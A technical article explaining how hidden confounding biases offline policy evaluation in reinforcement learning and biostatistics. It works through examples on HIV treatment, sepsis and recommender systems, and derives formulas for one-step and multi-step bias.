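# Confounding in offline policy evaluation: how the error persists or grows over many decisions

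## What offline policy evaluation estimates and what it assumes

Offline policy evaluation, also called off-policy evaluation, estimates how well a rule for making decisions would perform, using only records of decisions that someone else made. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions in sequence, and overlaps heavily with a branch of biostatistics in which researchers study the same question about courses of medical treatment. People use it when trying the rule out would be slow, expensive or dangerous. But whoever made the recorded decisions often knew things that were not recorded. An estimate that ignores this can have an error that no amount of data will reduce, and that error may behave quite differently over fifty decisions than over one.

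In an intensive care unit, a team treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, repeatedly decides whether to give antibiotics, whether to give drugs that raise blood pressure, and whether to put the patient on a ventilator. The hospital records the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, treatments and outcome. Someone proposing an automated treatment rule may want to use these records to estimate how many patients would survive under it before any patient is exposed to it. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) considers two such rules, which differ only in whether they prescribe antibiotics at the start. Comparing patients who got early antibiotics with those who did not can be misleading. Undiagnosed heart failure, for instance, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics,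 and it also worsens the patient's prospects. Emergency patients often have no earlier records in the hospital's system, so the heart failure may not appear in the data.

### The quantity to estimate

At each decision time $t$ the records hold a state $S_t$ (what the hospital measured), an action $A_t$ (what the team did) and a reward $R_t$, a number that scores the result. In the sepsis case the reward might be zero until the end of the stay and then 1 for survival. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ produced the records; here it is the habits and judgement of many clinicians, and nobody ever wrote it down. The evaluation policy $\pi_e$ is the proposed rule. One patient's stay is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, $H$. The value of the proposed rule is the total reward to expect from following it from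 start to end:

$$V(\pi_e)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}R_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma=1$, all rewards count equally. For problems with no natural end, Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that one can cut off the sum of discounted rewards after on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and accept a bounded error. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore means a horizon of roughly a hundred decisions.

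Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that the data come from a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action, so two functions describe the whole environment: the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and the mean reward $r(s,a)$. An analyst can always satisfy this property by using the entire recorded history, $h_t=(S_1,A_1,R_1,\dots,S_t)$, as the state, but after a few steps hardly any two patients will share a state. The history also omits any variable that was not recorded. Assuming that "the state contains everything relevant" therefore means assuming both that the state captures everything relevant in the recorded history and that no relevant variable went unrecorded.

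The value describes how well the policy would work for new patients. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) distinguishes this prospective question from the retrospective question of whether a particular patient who died would have lived under other treatment. Ordinary offline policy evaluation does not try to answer the retrospective question, which would also require an analyst to infer that patient's unobserved circumstances and hold them fixed.

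### What has to hold

The value is an average over outcomes that mostly did not happen. Statisticians describe these with potential outcomes, where $R_t(a_{1:t})$ and $S_{t+1}(a_{1:t})$ are the reward and next state that would follow if the patient received the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. With two possible actions at each of ten decisions, there are 1,024 action sequences, and each patient receives only one. Estimating what would have happened under the others requires three assumptions.

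Consistency links the records to the potential outcomes. If the patient received $a_{1:t}$, then the recorded $R_t$ equals $R_t(a_{1:t})$ and the recorded $S_{t+1}$ equals $S_{t+1}(a_{1:t})$. This requires each action, such as "give antibiotics", to mean one well-defined thing. A related condition is that one patient's treatment doesn't affect other patients' outcomes, which can fail when ventilators are scarce.

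Sequential ignorability concerns how the recorded decisions came about. At every step $t$, and for every action sequence $a_{1:H}$,

$$\big\{R_k(a_{1:k}),\,S_{k+1}(a_{1:k})\big\}_{k\ge t}\;\perp\;A_t\;\big|\;h_t$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among patients with the same recorded history, in other words, it is as if a coin decided who got the drug. The coin may be weighted, and the weighting may depend on anything in the history. It may not depend on an unrecorded variable that also bears on what happens next. Such a variable is a hidden confounder, and the heart failure above is one.

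Overlap requires that the recorded decisions include the ones the new rule would make. For every history that the evaluation policy can reach,

$$\pi_e(a\mid h_t)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\pi_b(a\mid h_t)>0$$

If no doctor ever withheld antibiotics from patients with a certain history, the records contain no information about how such patients fare without them. In practice, the probability that doctors chose each treatment under evaluation must also be well above zero.

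An analyst can check overlap, at least roughly, by counting. A sequentially randomised experiment guarantees sequential ignorability because the investigators draw each treatment with probabilities that depend only on the recorded history. *Causal Inference* (2024), the textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, states that outside such experiments the data cannot show whether the assumption holds, because a study with hidden confounding can produce the same records as a study without it. Analysts can then judge the assumption only from expert knowledge about how people made the decisions.

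Randomisation and logged action probabilities do not always rule out confounding. STAR\*D, a large American depression trial, randomised specific treatments only within each patient's stated preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that the choice between switching drugs and adding a second one was therefore observational. Randomisation does not prevent confounding when evaluating a policy that makes that choice. Similarly, a company may know exactly how often its software took each action in each recorded state and still have confounded data if the software also used features that nobody stored.

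How much one has to assume also depends on the policy. *Causal Inference* has an HIV example in which the database omits a clinic visit that affects both whether the patient gets the drug and the next reading of the CD4 count (a count of the immune cells that HIV destroys), but not the disease itself. One can still use these records to estimate the result of a fixed schedule such as "treat every month", but not of "treat when the reading is low", because one can't tell from them how often that rule would call for treatment. Nearly every policy of interest in reinforcement learning responds to observations in this way, so evaluating it requires the stronger condition.

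### Three ways to compute a value

Under the three assumptions, the probability of a whole episode under a policy $\pi$ is a product of two sorts of factor: the policy's own choices, $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$, and the environment's responses, $p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$. Replacing the doctors with the proposed rule changes the first sort and leaves the second alone. Divide the probability of an episode under one policy by its probability under the other, and the environment cancels. What remains is the importance weight, a product of one ratio per step:

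$$V(\pi_e)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\rho_t\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}R_t\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_e(A_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_b(A_t\mid h_t)}$$

Importance sampling weights each logged episode by how much more or less often the new policy would produce it, so an episode that the new policy would produce five times as often counts five times. A reward at step 3 cannot depend on the decision at step 7, so we can weight each reward $R_t$ by only the probability ratios for decisions up to step $t$, which usually reduces the estimate's variance.

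Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses regression and works backwards from the last decision. Set $\hat q_{H+1}=0$ and then, for $t=H,\dots,1$, fit

$$\hat q_t(h,a)\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[R_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid h_{t+1})\,\hat q_{t+1}(h_{t+1},a')\;\Big|\;h_t=h,\,A_t=a\Big]$$

Each regression estimates how much reward is still to come if the patient gets $a$ now and the new policy takes over afterwards, using the next step's estimate in its target. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of $\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid S_1)\,\hat q_1(S_1,a)$ over the starting states.

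Model-based evaluation estimates the environment itself, usually as an MDP, and then runs the new policy inside the estimate. With fitted starting probabilities $\hat\mu$, transitions $\hat P$ and rewards $\hat r$,

$$\hat V=\sum_{s_{1:H},\,a_{1:H}}\hat\mu(s_1)\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

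This approach is like building a flight simulator from flight logs. A long horizon has too many terms to add up directly, so evaluators simulate episodes in the fitted model or work backwards through it from the last decision.

Importance sampling requires the behaviour policy but not a description of the environment, while the two regression methods require the opposite. A fourth method, the doubly robust estimator, adds importance-weighted corrections to a regression estimate.

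### A two-step example

*Causal Inference* describes an imaginary trial, small enough to work by hand, with 32,000 people with HIV and two treatment decisions for each person. The investigators flip a fair coin to decide the first treatment. A month later they measure the CD4 count and give the second treatment with probability 0.4 if the count is high and 0.8 if it is low. Each person then gets a final health score, where higher is better, but the treatment has no effect on anyone's score. The CD4 count is a recorded confounder because it affects the probability of the second treatment and is correlated with the final score. They are correlated because both reflect how badly the virus has damaged the immune system, which is unobserved.

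The last two columns give the importance weights for two policies, "always treat" and "never treat". A person who was treated, had a high count and was treated again has weight $1/(0.5\times0.4)=5$ under "always treat".

| People | First treatment | CD4 count | Second treatment | Mean score | Weight, always treat | Weight, never treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | no | high | no | 84 | 0 | 3.33 |
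| 1,600 | no | high | yes | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,400 | no | low | no | 52 | 0 | 10 |
| 9,600 | no | low | yes | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,800 | yes | high | no | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,200 | yes | high | yes | 76 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,600 | yes | low | no | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,400 | yes | low | yes | 44 | 2.5 | 0 |

For "always treat", importance sampling gives $(3{,}200\times5\times76+6{,}400\times2.5\times44)/32{,}000=60$.

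FQE starts at the second decision. Among people treated the first time, it estimates an expected score after a second treatment of 76 for those with a high count and 44 for those with a low one. It then averages these two figures over all 16,000 people who got the first treatment, whatever happened to them later. Half of them had high counts, so the estimate is 60.

The model-based calculation estimates that the first treatment leads to a high count with probability 0.5, applies "always treat" in that model, and gets $0.5\times76+0.5\times44=60$. For a table like this one, it does the same arithmetic as FQE in a different order, and Rawat notes that the two methods give the same result whenever there are few enough states to tabulate. Their results differ once the analyst has to fit curves.

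Every method also gives 60 for "never treat". Without the first treatment, only a quarter of people have high counts, so the average is $0.25\times84+0.75\times52=60$. The methods therefore correctly estimate no difference between the policies.

### Why one ordinary regression fails

People treated twice have an average score of 54.7, compared with 68.0 for people treated at neither step, so treatment appears to lower the average score by 13.3 points. This comparison is misleading because a low count triggered the second treatment. As the table shows, two thirds of those treated twice had low counts, compared with half of everyone who got the first treatment.

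The usual remedy is to adjust for the CD4 count. Within the high-count group the difference is $76-84=-8$, and within the low-count group it is $44-52=-8$. No weighted average of $-8$ and $-8$ is zero. Nor is the fit to blame. Code treatment as 1 and a low count as 1, and the equation

$$\text{score}=84-8\times\text{first treatment}-32\times\text{low count}$$

reproduces all eight rows exactly. It is a perfect regression with every recorded confounder in it, and it charges eight points to a treatment that does nothing.

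The first treatment raises the CD4 count, so someone whose count is low despite the drug probably has a more damaged immune system than someone whose count is low without it. Comparing treated and untreated people with the same count therefore compares sicker people with healthier ones. Neither including the count throughout the analysis nor leaving it out works, because adjusting for it is necessary to estimate the effect of the second decision but biases the estimate for the first. The sequential methods avoid this problem by handling the decisions one at a time. FQE uses the CD4 count in the regression for the second decision, then averages over it before moving to the first.

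James Robins analysed this problem in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), using factory work as the motivating example. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs. Leaving ends their exposure to harmful substances at work, but it also predicts a higher risk of death. When past exposure also affects who leaves, the standard analysis may understate the harm whether or not it adjusts for leaving. Robins reanalysed data on copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found higher mortality, both overall and from lung cancer, which the standard methods had missed. In *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2000), Robins, Hernan and Brumback gave two conditions under which standard methods can be biased: a recorded variable predicts both the outcome and later treatment, and past treatment predicts that variable. Both conditions hold in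 almost any setting where doctors adjust treatment to how a patient is doing.

The mistake can reverse a decision. Rawat simulated a programme in which counsellors visit struggling families more often, and the visits help the worst-off families. A regression of the final outcome on the number of visits gave a negative coefficient because families in trouble received more visits, so an analyst relying on it would cancel all visits. Cancelling them achieves 81% of the best attainable value, while visiting every family achieves 94%. With 10,000 simulated families, the sequential calculation found the best policy.

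### Sampling error, bad models and hidden confounding

In the HIV example, the table had no noise, the calculations involved no curve-fitting, and the investigators had recorded the one variable that mattered. Real studies fall short on all three, and the resulting errors need different treatments.

Sampling error comes from having finitely many episodes. It typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, but it can be enormous when there are few. Rawat works through a log of twelve episodes, each with four decisions, in which the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the evaluation policy always makes one definite choice. Every per-step ratio is therefore either 0 or 2. Only one episode matches the evaluation policy at all four steps, so it gets weight 16 and the others get weight 0. The estimate is 2.97, while the true value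 is 2.05. Longer horizons make sampling error much worse for importance sampling, though more data still eliminate it in principle. In another of Rawat's simulated problems, the variance of the weight is 2.8 at four steps, 256 at sixteen and about 5.8 billion at sixty-four.

A model is badly specified when its form cannot match reality, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. With more data, its estimates converge on a wrong value. In a one-step simulation by Rawat, a regression that omitted how the treatment's effect varied between individuals had a bias of $-0.072$ with 1,000 observations, and its error levelled off as the sample grew. With the missing term restored, the bias was $-0.001$. Fixing this kind of bias therefore takes a better model of variables the analyst already has, but it is harder to know when the model is wrong. Jiang and Li regard this difficulty as the main reason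 to distrust regression estimates, since the data rarely show how large the bias is.

Deleting the CD4 column from the HIV table creates hidden confounding. An analyst without that column would find that 60% of the people treated once were treated again, and would give everyone treated twice the weight $1/(0.5\times0.6)=3.33$. Importance sampling, FQE and the model-based calculation would then all value "always treat" at 54.7 and "never treat" at 68.0, a loss of 13.3 points from a harmless treatment. Increasing the sample from 32,000 people to 32 million would not change these estimates. A better model would not help either, because with only two yes-or-no treatments left in the data, the regression is already as flexible as it can be. The cancellation behind the importance weight has failed, and the scores of people whom the investigators chose to treat twice no longer match the scores that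 would follow from treating everyone twice.

Close agreement among several estimators is some evidence about noise and model fit, but none about hidden confounding, which pushes them all the same way. Robins and colleagues state that with unmeasured confounders, no method can give an unbiased estimate unless the analyst adds strong assumptions from outside the data. One such assumption is a cap, written $\Gamma$, on how far the hidden variable can shift the odds of a recorded action.

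## How one confounded decision biases the estimate, and why learned policies exploit it

Hiding one column of the HIV table made a harmless treatment look harmful. That example had two decisions, but the error can occur with just one, and in that case there is an exact formula for it.

### The bias in one step

Suppose clinicians decide once per patient whether to give a treatment. Half of the patients have just had a shock, a sudden deterioration that the clinicians noticed but nobody recorded. The treatment fails with probability 0.04 in patients without the shock and 0.16 in patients with it. If everyone got the treatment, the failure rate would be $0.5\times0.04+0.5\times0.16=0.10$.

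The clinicians are wary of treating unstable patients. They treat two thirds of those without the shock and one third of those with it. For 6,000 patients, the result looks like this, except that the logs lack the "hidden shock" column:

| Patients | Hidden shock | Treated | Failures among the treated | Weight that would correct the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | no | 2,000 | 80 | 0.75 |
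| 3,000 | yes | 1,000 | 160 | 1.5 |

An analyst finds 240 failures among 3,000 treated patients, a rate of 0.08. The true rate is 0.10. The estimate is too low because only a third of the treated patients had the shock, compared with half of all patients.

To get the general formula, write $x$ for the recorded state, $u$ for the hidden value and $m(x,a,u)$ for the mean outcome of action $a$. Assume that $u$ is unrelated to $x$. A policy that always chose $a$ would produce the average $\sum_u p(u)\,m(x,a,u)$. The logged average for $a$ is $\sum_u p(u\mid x,a)\,m(x,a,u)$, which uses the mix of hidden values among the cases that got $a$. By Bayes' rule, that mix is

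$$p(u\mid x,a)=p(u)\,\frac{\pi_b(a\mid x,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid x)}$$

So the logged cases over-represent the hidden values that favoured $a$, by exactly the ratio on the right. Dividing by the ratio undoes this. With $Y$ for the outcome and $Y(a)$ for the outcome that would follow $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_b(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x,u)}\,Y\;\Big|\;x,a\right]$$

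This is Proposition 1 of *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022). In the example, the weights are $0.5/(2/3)=0.75$ and $0.5/(1/3)=1.5$, and the corrected count is $80\times0.75+160\times1.5=300$ failures per 3,000, a rate of 0.10. The analyst can't do this calculation because the weights depend on $u$. The proposition holds for any function of the state, action and next state, so it covers both the transition probabilities in model-based evaluation and the regression targets in FQE.

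Subtracting the true average from the logged one gives the bias:

$$b(x,a)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_u\big(\pi_b(a\mid x,u),\,m(x,a,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a\mid x)}$$

For a hidden variable with two values, the covariance is the product of the two values' probabilities, the gap in treatment probability between them and the gap in outcome between them. Here the covariance is $0.25\times(-1/3)\times0.12=-0.01$, and dividing it by 0.5 gives $-0.02$. The formula does not include the sample size.

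The bias vanishes if the clinicians' choice does not depend on the hidden variable once the recorded state is fixed, or if the outcome of the action does not depend on it. Had they tossed a coin, or had the shock been harmless, the logged rate would have been right. (With three or more hidden values the contributions can also happen to cancel, but nobody should count on that.)

Confounding can make the estimate too low or too high. Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that a drug looks less effective than it is if doctors gave it to the sickest patients. If doctors gave it only to the patients who would benefit most, it looks effective for everyone.

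Importance weighting has the same error. The analyst estimates the probability of treatment as one half and gives each treated patient a weight of 2, when the correct weights are 1.5 without the shock and 3 with it. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, derive the resulting bias, which for a single recorded state is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[Y\,\pi_e(A)\left(\frac{1}{\hat\pi_b(A)}-\frac{1}{\pi_b(A\mid u)}\right)\right]$$

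For "treat everyone" this again comes to $-0.02$.

They also prove that the usual checks on logged data can't detect the problem. One common check is whether the importance weights average 1, as they should for any evaluation policy. The example passes, because half the patients have weight 2 and half have weight 0. Another check compares how often each action occurs with its estimated probability, but this always passes when the analyst estimated the probabilities by counting the actions.

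### Two definitions of Γ

The cap $\Gamma$ applies to the odds of an action, which are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it. The same letter is used for two different caps.

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed comparing the odds given the hidden value with the average odds for the same recorded state:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\text{odds}(a\mid x,u)}{\text{odds}(a\mid x)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

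Paul Rosenbaum's version, also from statistics, compares any two hidden values $u$ and $u'$ with each other:

$$\frac{\text{odds}(a\mid x,u)}{\text{odds}(a\mid x,u')}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

On both scales, $\Gamma=1$ means no hidden confounding. Tan (2022), in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, distinguishes them by writing $\Lambda$ for the first, but much of the literature on policies does not. Bruns-Smith uses $\Gamma$ for Tan's scale, and Namkoong and colleagues use it for Rosenbaum's.

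In the example, the odds of treatment are 2 without the shock, 1/2 with it, and 1 on average. On Tan's scale $\Gamma=2$, because the odds with and without the shock each differ from the average by a factor of 2, and on Rosenbaum's $\Gamma=4$, because they differ from each other by a factor of 4. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) describes Tan's model as limiting a radius around a reference point and Rosenbaum's as limiting a diameter.

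Limits on Tan's and Rosenbaum's scales can be converted into each other only within a range. In *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) show that a limit of $\Gamma$ on Tan's scale implies a limit of $\Gamma^2$ on Rosenbaum's, while a limit of $\Gamma$ on Rosenbaum's implies the same limit on Tan's. A conclusion that holds at $\Gamma=2$ on Tan's scale is therefore robust to at least as much confounding as one that holds at $\Gamma=2$ on Rosenbaum's, and possibly to much more.

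Both numbers limit how strongly the hidden variable affects the decision, but not how strongly it affects the outcome, so neither measures the bias. If the shock had no effect on the outcome, $\Gamma$ would still be 2 and the bias would be zero.

How much bias a given $\Gamma$ allows also depends on how common the action is. On Tan's scale, Bruns-Smith shows that the correcting weight must lie between $\pi_b+(1-\pi_b)/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma+\pi_b(1-\Gamma)$, where $\pi_b$ is short for $\pi_b(a\mid x)$. At $\Gamma=2$ and $\pi_b=0.5$, these limits are 0.75 and 1.5, the two weights in the table. At the same $\Gamma$, the limits for an action that clinicians take 95% of the time are 0.975 and 1.05, so the logged average can't be far off. For an action they take 5% of the time, the limits are 0.525 and 1.95. This makes improvements on current practice harder to evaluate, since they usually consist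 of things clinicians seldom do.

### Why a learned policy fares worse than a fixed one

The bias in a policy's estimated value is the average of the biases of the actions it takes, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid x)\,b(x,a)\big]$. If someone wrote the policy without looking at the logs, there is no reason for it to favour actions with positive biases, and some of the errors may cancel. A learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimated value, which includes the biases, so it tends to favour actions whose biases are positive.

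In a simple example, three treatments, A, B and C, are equally good. Each fails with probability 0.04 without the shock and 0.16 with it, so each has a true success rate of 0.90. Clinicians use all three equally often overall, but they prefer A for patients with the shock and C for patients without it.

| Treatment | Probability of use, no shock | Probability of use, shock | True success rate | Logged success rate | Bias |
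|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 4/9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| B | 3/9 | 3/9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 4/9 | 2/9 | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |

A policy that chooses among the three at random has an estimated value of 0.90, which is correct. A policy learned from these logs always chooses C, with an estimated value of 0.92 but an actual value of 0.90.

If the hidden variable changes the outcome by the same amount under every action, the biases in the actions' estimated values sum to zero when weighted by how often clinicians took each action. This is because the probabilities of the actions sum to 1 for every value of the hidden variable. So if one action looks worse than it is, another looks better than it is. If the hidden variable's effect differs between actions and clinicians are good at matching treatments to patients, every action can look better than it is.

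Personalising a policy creates more opportunities for error. A second hospital of the same size could have clinicians with the opposite habits, so that A is the treatment for stable patients. "Always give C" would then have a bias of +0.02 in the first hospital and −0.02 in the second, which averages to zero. The learned policy would give C in the first hospital and A in the second, so its bias would be +0.02 in both. Kallus and Zhou warn that personalised policies "exploit individual-level effects that are not really there".

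So far the only damage is a false promise, because the treatments were equally good. When they differ, the policy can also choose the wrong one. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of an action and $b(a)$ its bias, let $a^*$ be the best action and let $\hat a$ be the one with the highest estimate. Then $Q(\hat a)+b(\hat a)\ge Q(a^*)+b(a^*)$, which rearranges to

$$0\;\le\;Q(a^*)-Q(\hat a)\;\le\;b(\hat a)-b(a^*)$$

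The chosen action's bias is thus never below that of the best action, and the loss from choosing wrongly is at most the gap between the two biases. In the table, the biases of C and A differ by 0.04. If A's true success rate were 0.93, its estimate from the logs would be 0.91, and the learned policy would still choose C. Selection raises the estimate for a learned policy above what it would otherwise be, but the estimate can still be too low, since every available action might have a negative bias.

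Jeunen and London simulated a case where recommending the wrong item loses a lot of reward. A popular item earns an average reward of 0.7 from all users, while a niche item earns 1 from a minority and nothing from the rest. The logging system can tell the two groups apart and mostly shows the niche item to the minority. If the minority is 40% of users and the system shows each group the wrong item 10% of the time, the niche item's true value is 0.40, but its logged average is about 0.86, so it appears better than the popular item. Even with two million samples, their confounded estimator picked the niche item unless the logging system made mistakes often enough to weaken the confounding.

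In real data, the learned policy can change greatly once the analyst allows for hidden confounding. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a job-training programme and Head Start, an American preschool programme. People decided for themselves whether to take the training, and parents decided whether to enrol their children in Head Start. Standard policy learning would train nearly everyone and enrol no children in Head Start. Methods that allow for hidden confounding would train people more selectively and prioritise disadvantaged children for Head Start. Nobody knows the true values of these policies, so the comparison shows only that the recommendation depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about confounding.

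### What a held-out sample can fix

Learned policies also look too good for a more familiar reason, the winner's curse (or optimiser's curse). Suppose there is no confounding, the three treatments are equally good, and the logs hold 300 patients for each. By luck alone, the best-looking treatment will on average appear about 1.5 percentage points better than it is. With 30,000 patients for each, it will appear about 0.15 points better.

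The remedy is to learn the policy on one part of the data and evaluate it on another. Luck in the first part has no bearing on the second, so the over-optimism disappears. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), it is enough to keep the test outcomes away from the learning algorithm and then apply importance weighting to them. But the split has to separate learning the policy from evaluating it. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) used simulated outcomes with known effects to test rules that treat the people with the highest scores. Splitting the data between learning and evaluation made the bias 58–92% smaller. Splitting it only when fitting the outcome model made the estimates more optimistic than not splitting at all. Li generated the logged decisions from recorded variables, so the smaller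 bias comes from avoiding data reuse, not from reducing confounding.

With the hidden shock back in the example, the same clinicians treated the held-out patients and again gave C mostly to those without the shock. C's success rate in the held-out sample is therefore also 0.92, apart from noise.

Misspecified models cause a partly similar problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, then collapses to zero at the maximum. Suppose the benefit peaks at 90% of the maximum dose. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from randomly assigned doses then predicts 95% of the best possible outcome at full dose, although the true outcome there is zero. Refitting on a held-out sample gives the same line. In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, where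 by construction no policy could beat random assignment, this kind of model-based evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%.

But those errors come from the model, and when treatments are randomly assigned, importance weighting on held-out outcomes gives an unbiased estimate however bad the model is. With hidden confounding, the logs alone don't allow a similar correction for the bias. The patients who got C really did succeed 92% of the time, but they were not typical patients.

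A randomised experiment exposes the error. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy side by side. Kallus and Zhou recount that the observational study suggested a 40–50% reduction in coronary heart disease, but the trial's investigators stopped the hormone arm early because heart disease had risen dangerously. One suspected reason for the discrepancy is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well.

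Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, adjusted by an artificial bonus for treatment that represented its other benefits. For intermediate bonuses, rules learned by assuming no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody. For large bonuses, where treating most women was right, the same rules did well and beat their more cautious rules, which allowed for confounding. The harm confounding does to a learned policy therefore depends on how close the true values of treating and not treating are, as the inequality above implies.

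## When the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step

The clinicians in the shock example made one decision per patient. Suppose they now decide every hour, and each hour the patient has an even chance of a new, unrecorded shock, whatever happened earlier. The policy under evaluation treats everyone every hour. At each decision, the failure rate estimated from the logs is still 0.08 when the true rate is 0.10, but that error now affects the estimated value of a whole course of treatment.

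A shock of this kind is a memoryless confounder. In Bruns-Smith's example from economics, the Federal Reserve adjusts its policy in response to oil-price shocks, and events such as earthquakes in oil fields plausibly occur independently from one quarter to the next. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, add the example of a shop manager who changes prices after noticing that the day is unusually busy, which nobody records. Their definition lets the hidden variable depend on the current recorded state, as long as earlier states, actions and hidden values give no further information about it.

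Medicine offers fewer good examples. Bruns-Smith thinks the unrecorded variables of interest in medicine almost always persist, and *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) calls the memoryless setting restrictive. The meaning of "memoryless" also varies. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) use it for a condition that they say can hold even for a fixed trait such as a patient's socio-economic status, which counts as persistent in this report.

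### Why the recorded states remain Markov

The evaluation policy chooses actions from the recorded state $s$ alone, so its choice carries no information about the hidden value $u$. Nor does the earlier history, once $s$ is known. The probability of the next recorded state under this policy is therefore

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_u p(u\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,u)$$

The history does not appear in this formula, so the recorded states form an ordinary MDP, and the policy's value in that MDP is its true value.

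In the logs, the clinicians' action does carry information about $u$. Bayes' rule gives the same correction as in the one-step case:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_u \lambda_u\,p(u\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,u),\qquad \lambda_u=\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

The observed transition probabilities don't depend on the history here either, so the logs look exactly like data from an MDP with the right states, actions and rewards but the wrong transition probabilities. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, importance sampling, FQE and model-based evaluation all converge on $\hat V$, the policy's value in this wrong MDP. The policy's true value is $V$.

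Both formulas assume that the hidden variable affects rewards only through the next recorded state. Bruns-Smith and Zhou regard this assumption as hardly restrictive. If the hidden variable also affects a reward directly, each step has a reward error as well as a transition error.

If the hidden variable persisted from step to step, past recorded states would usually help to predict the next one, even after the analyst had accounted for the present. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the recorded states and actions are Markov if and only if the confounder is memoryless. One condition is that the hidden variable affects the clinicians' choices. Another, called faithfulness, is that no two dependences cancel exactly. An analyst can therefore test for memory in the hidden variable without observing it.

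Passing this test is no evidence that confounding is weak, because $\hat P$ is Markov however strongly the shock influences the clinicians. If the records fail the test, adding the previous state and action to the current state sometimes helps, for instance when the hidden variable is an unrecorded side effect of the last dose. It would not help much with socio-economic status, which persists throughout and which medical records rarely capture indirectly.

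### Splitting the error into steps

Write $V_t(s)$ for the true value of being in state $s$ at step $t$, and $\hat V_t(s)$ for its value in the wrong MDP. Each is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, so subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

$$\hat V_t(s)-V_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}\Big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{t+1}(s')-P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

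Now add and subtract $P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{t+1}(s')$ inside the brackets. They become

$$\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\hat V_{t+1}(s')\;+\;P(s'\mid s,a)\big[\hat V_{t+1}(s')-V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

The first part is the error made at this step. The second is the error at the next step, averaged over where the patient really goes. Applying the same move to that second part, again and again until the last decision, gives

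$$\hat V-V=\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e,P}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid S_t,A_t)-P(s'\mid S_t,A_t)\big)\,\hat V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

The sum stops at $H-1$ because no reward follows the last transition. The identity is exact, and reinforcement learning researchers widely use versions of it. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states it for two processes with the same rewards, and *Optimism in Face of a Context* (2022) proves it by backward induction. One can also swap the two processes, averaging over the states the policy would visit in the wrong MDP and using the true values of what follows.

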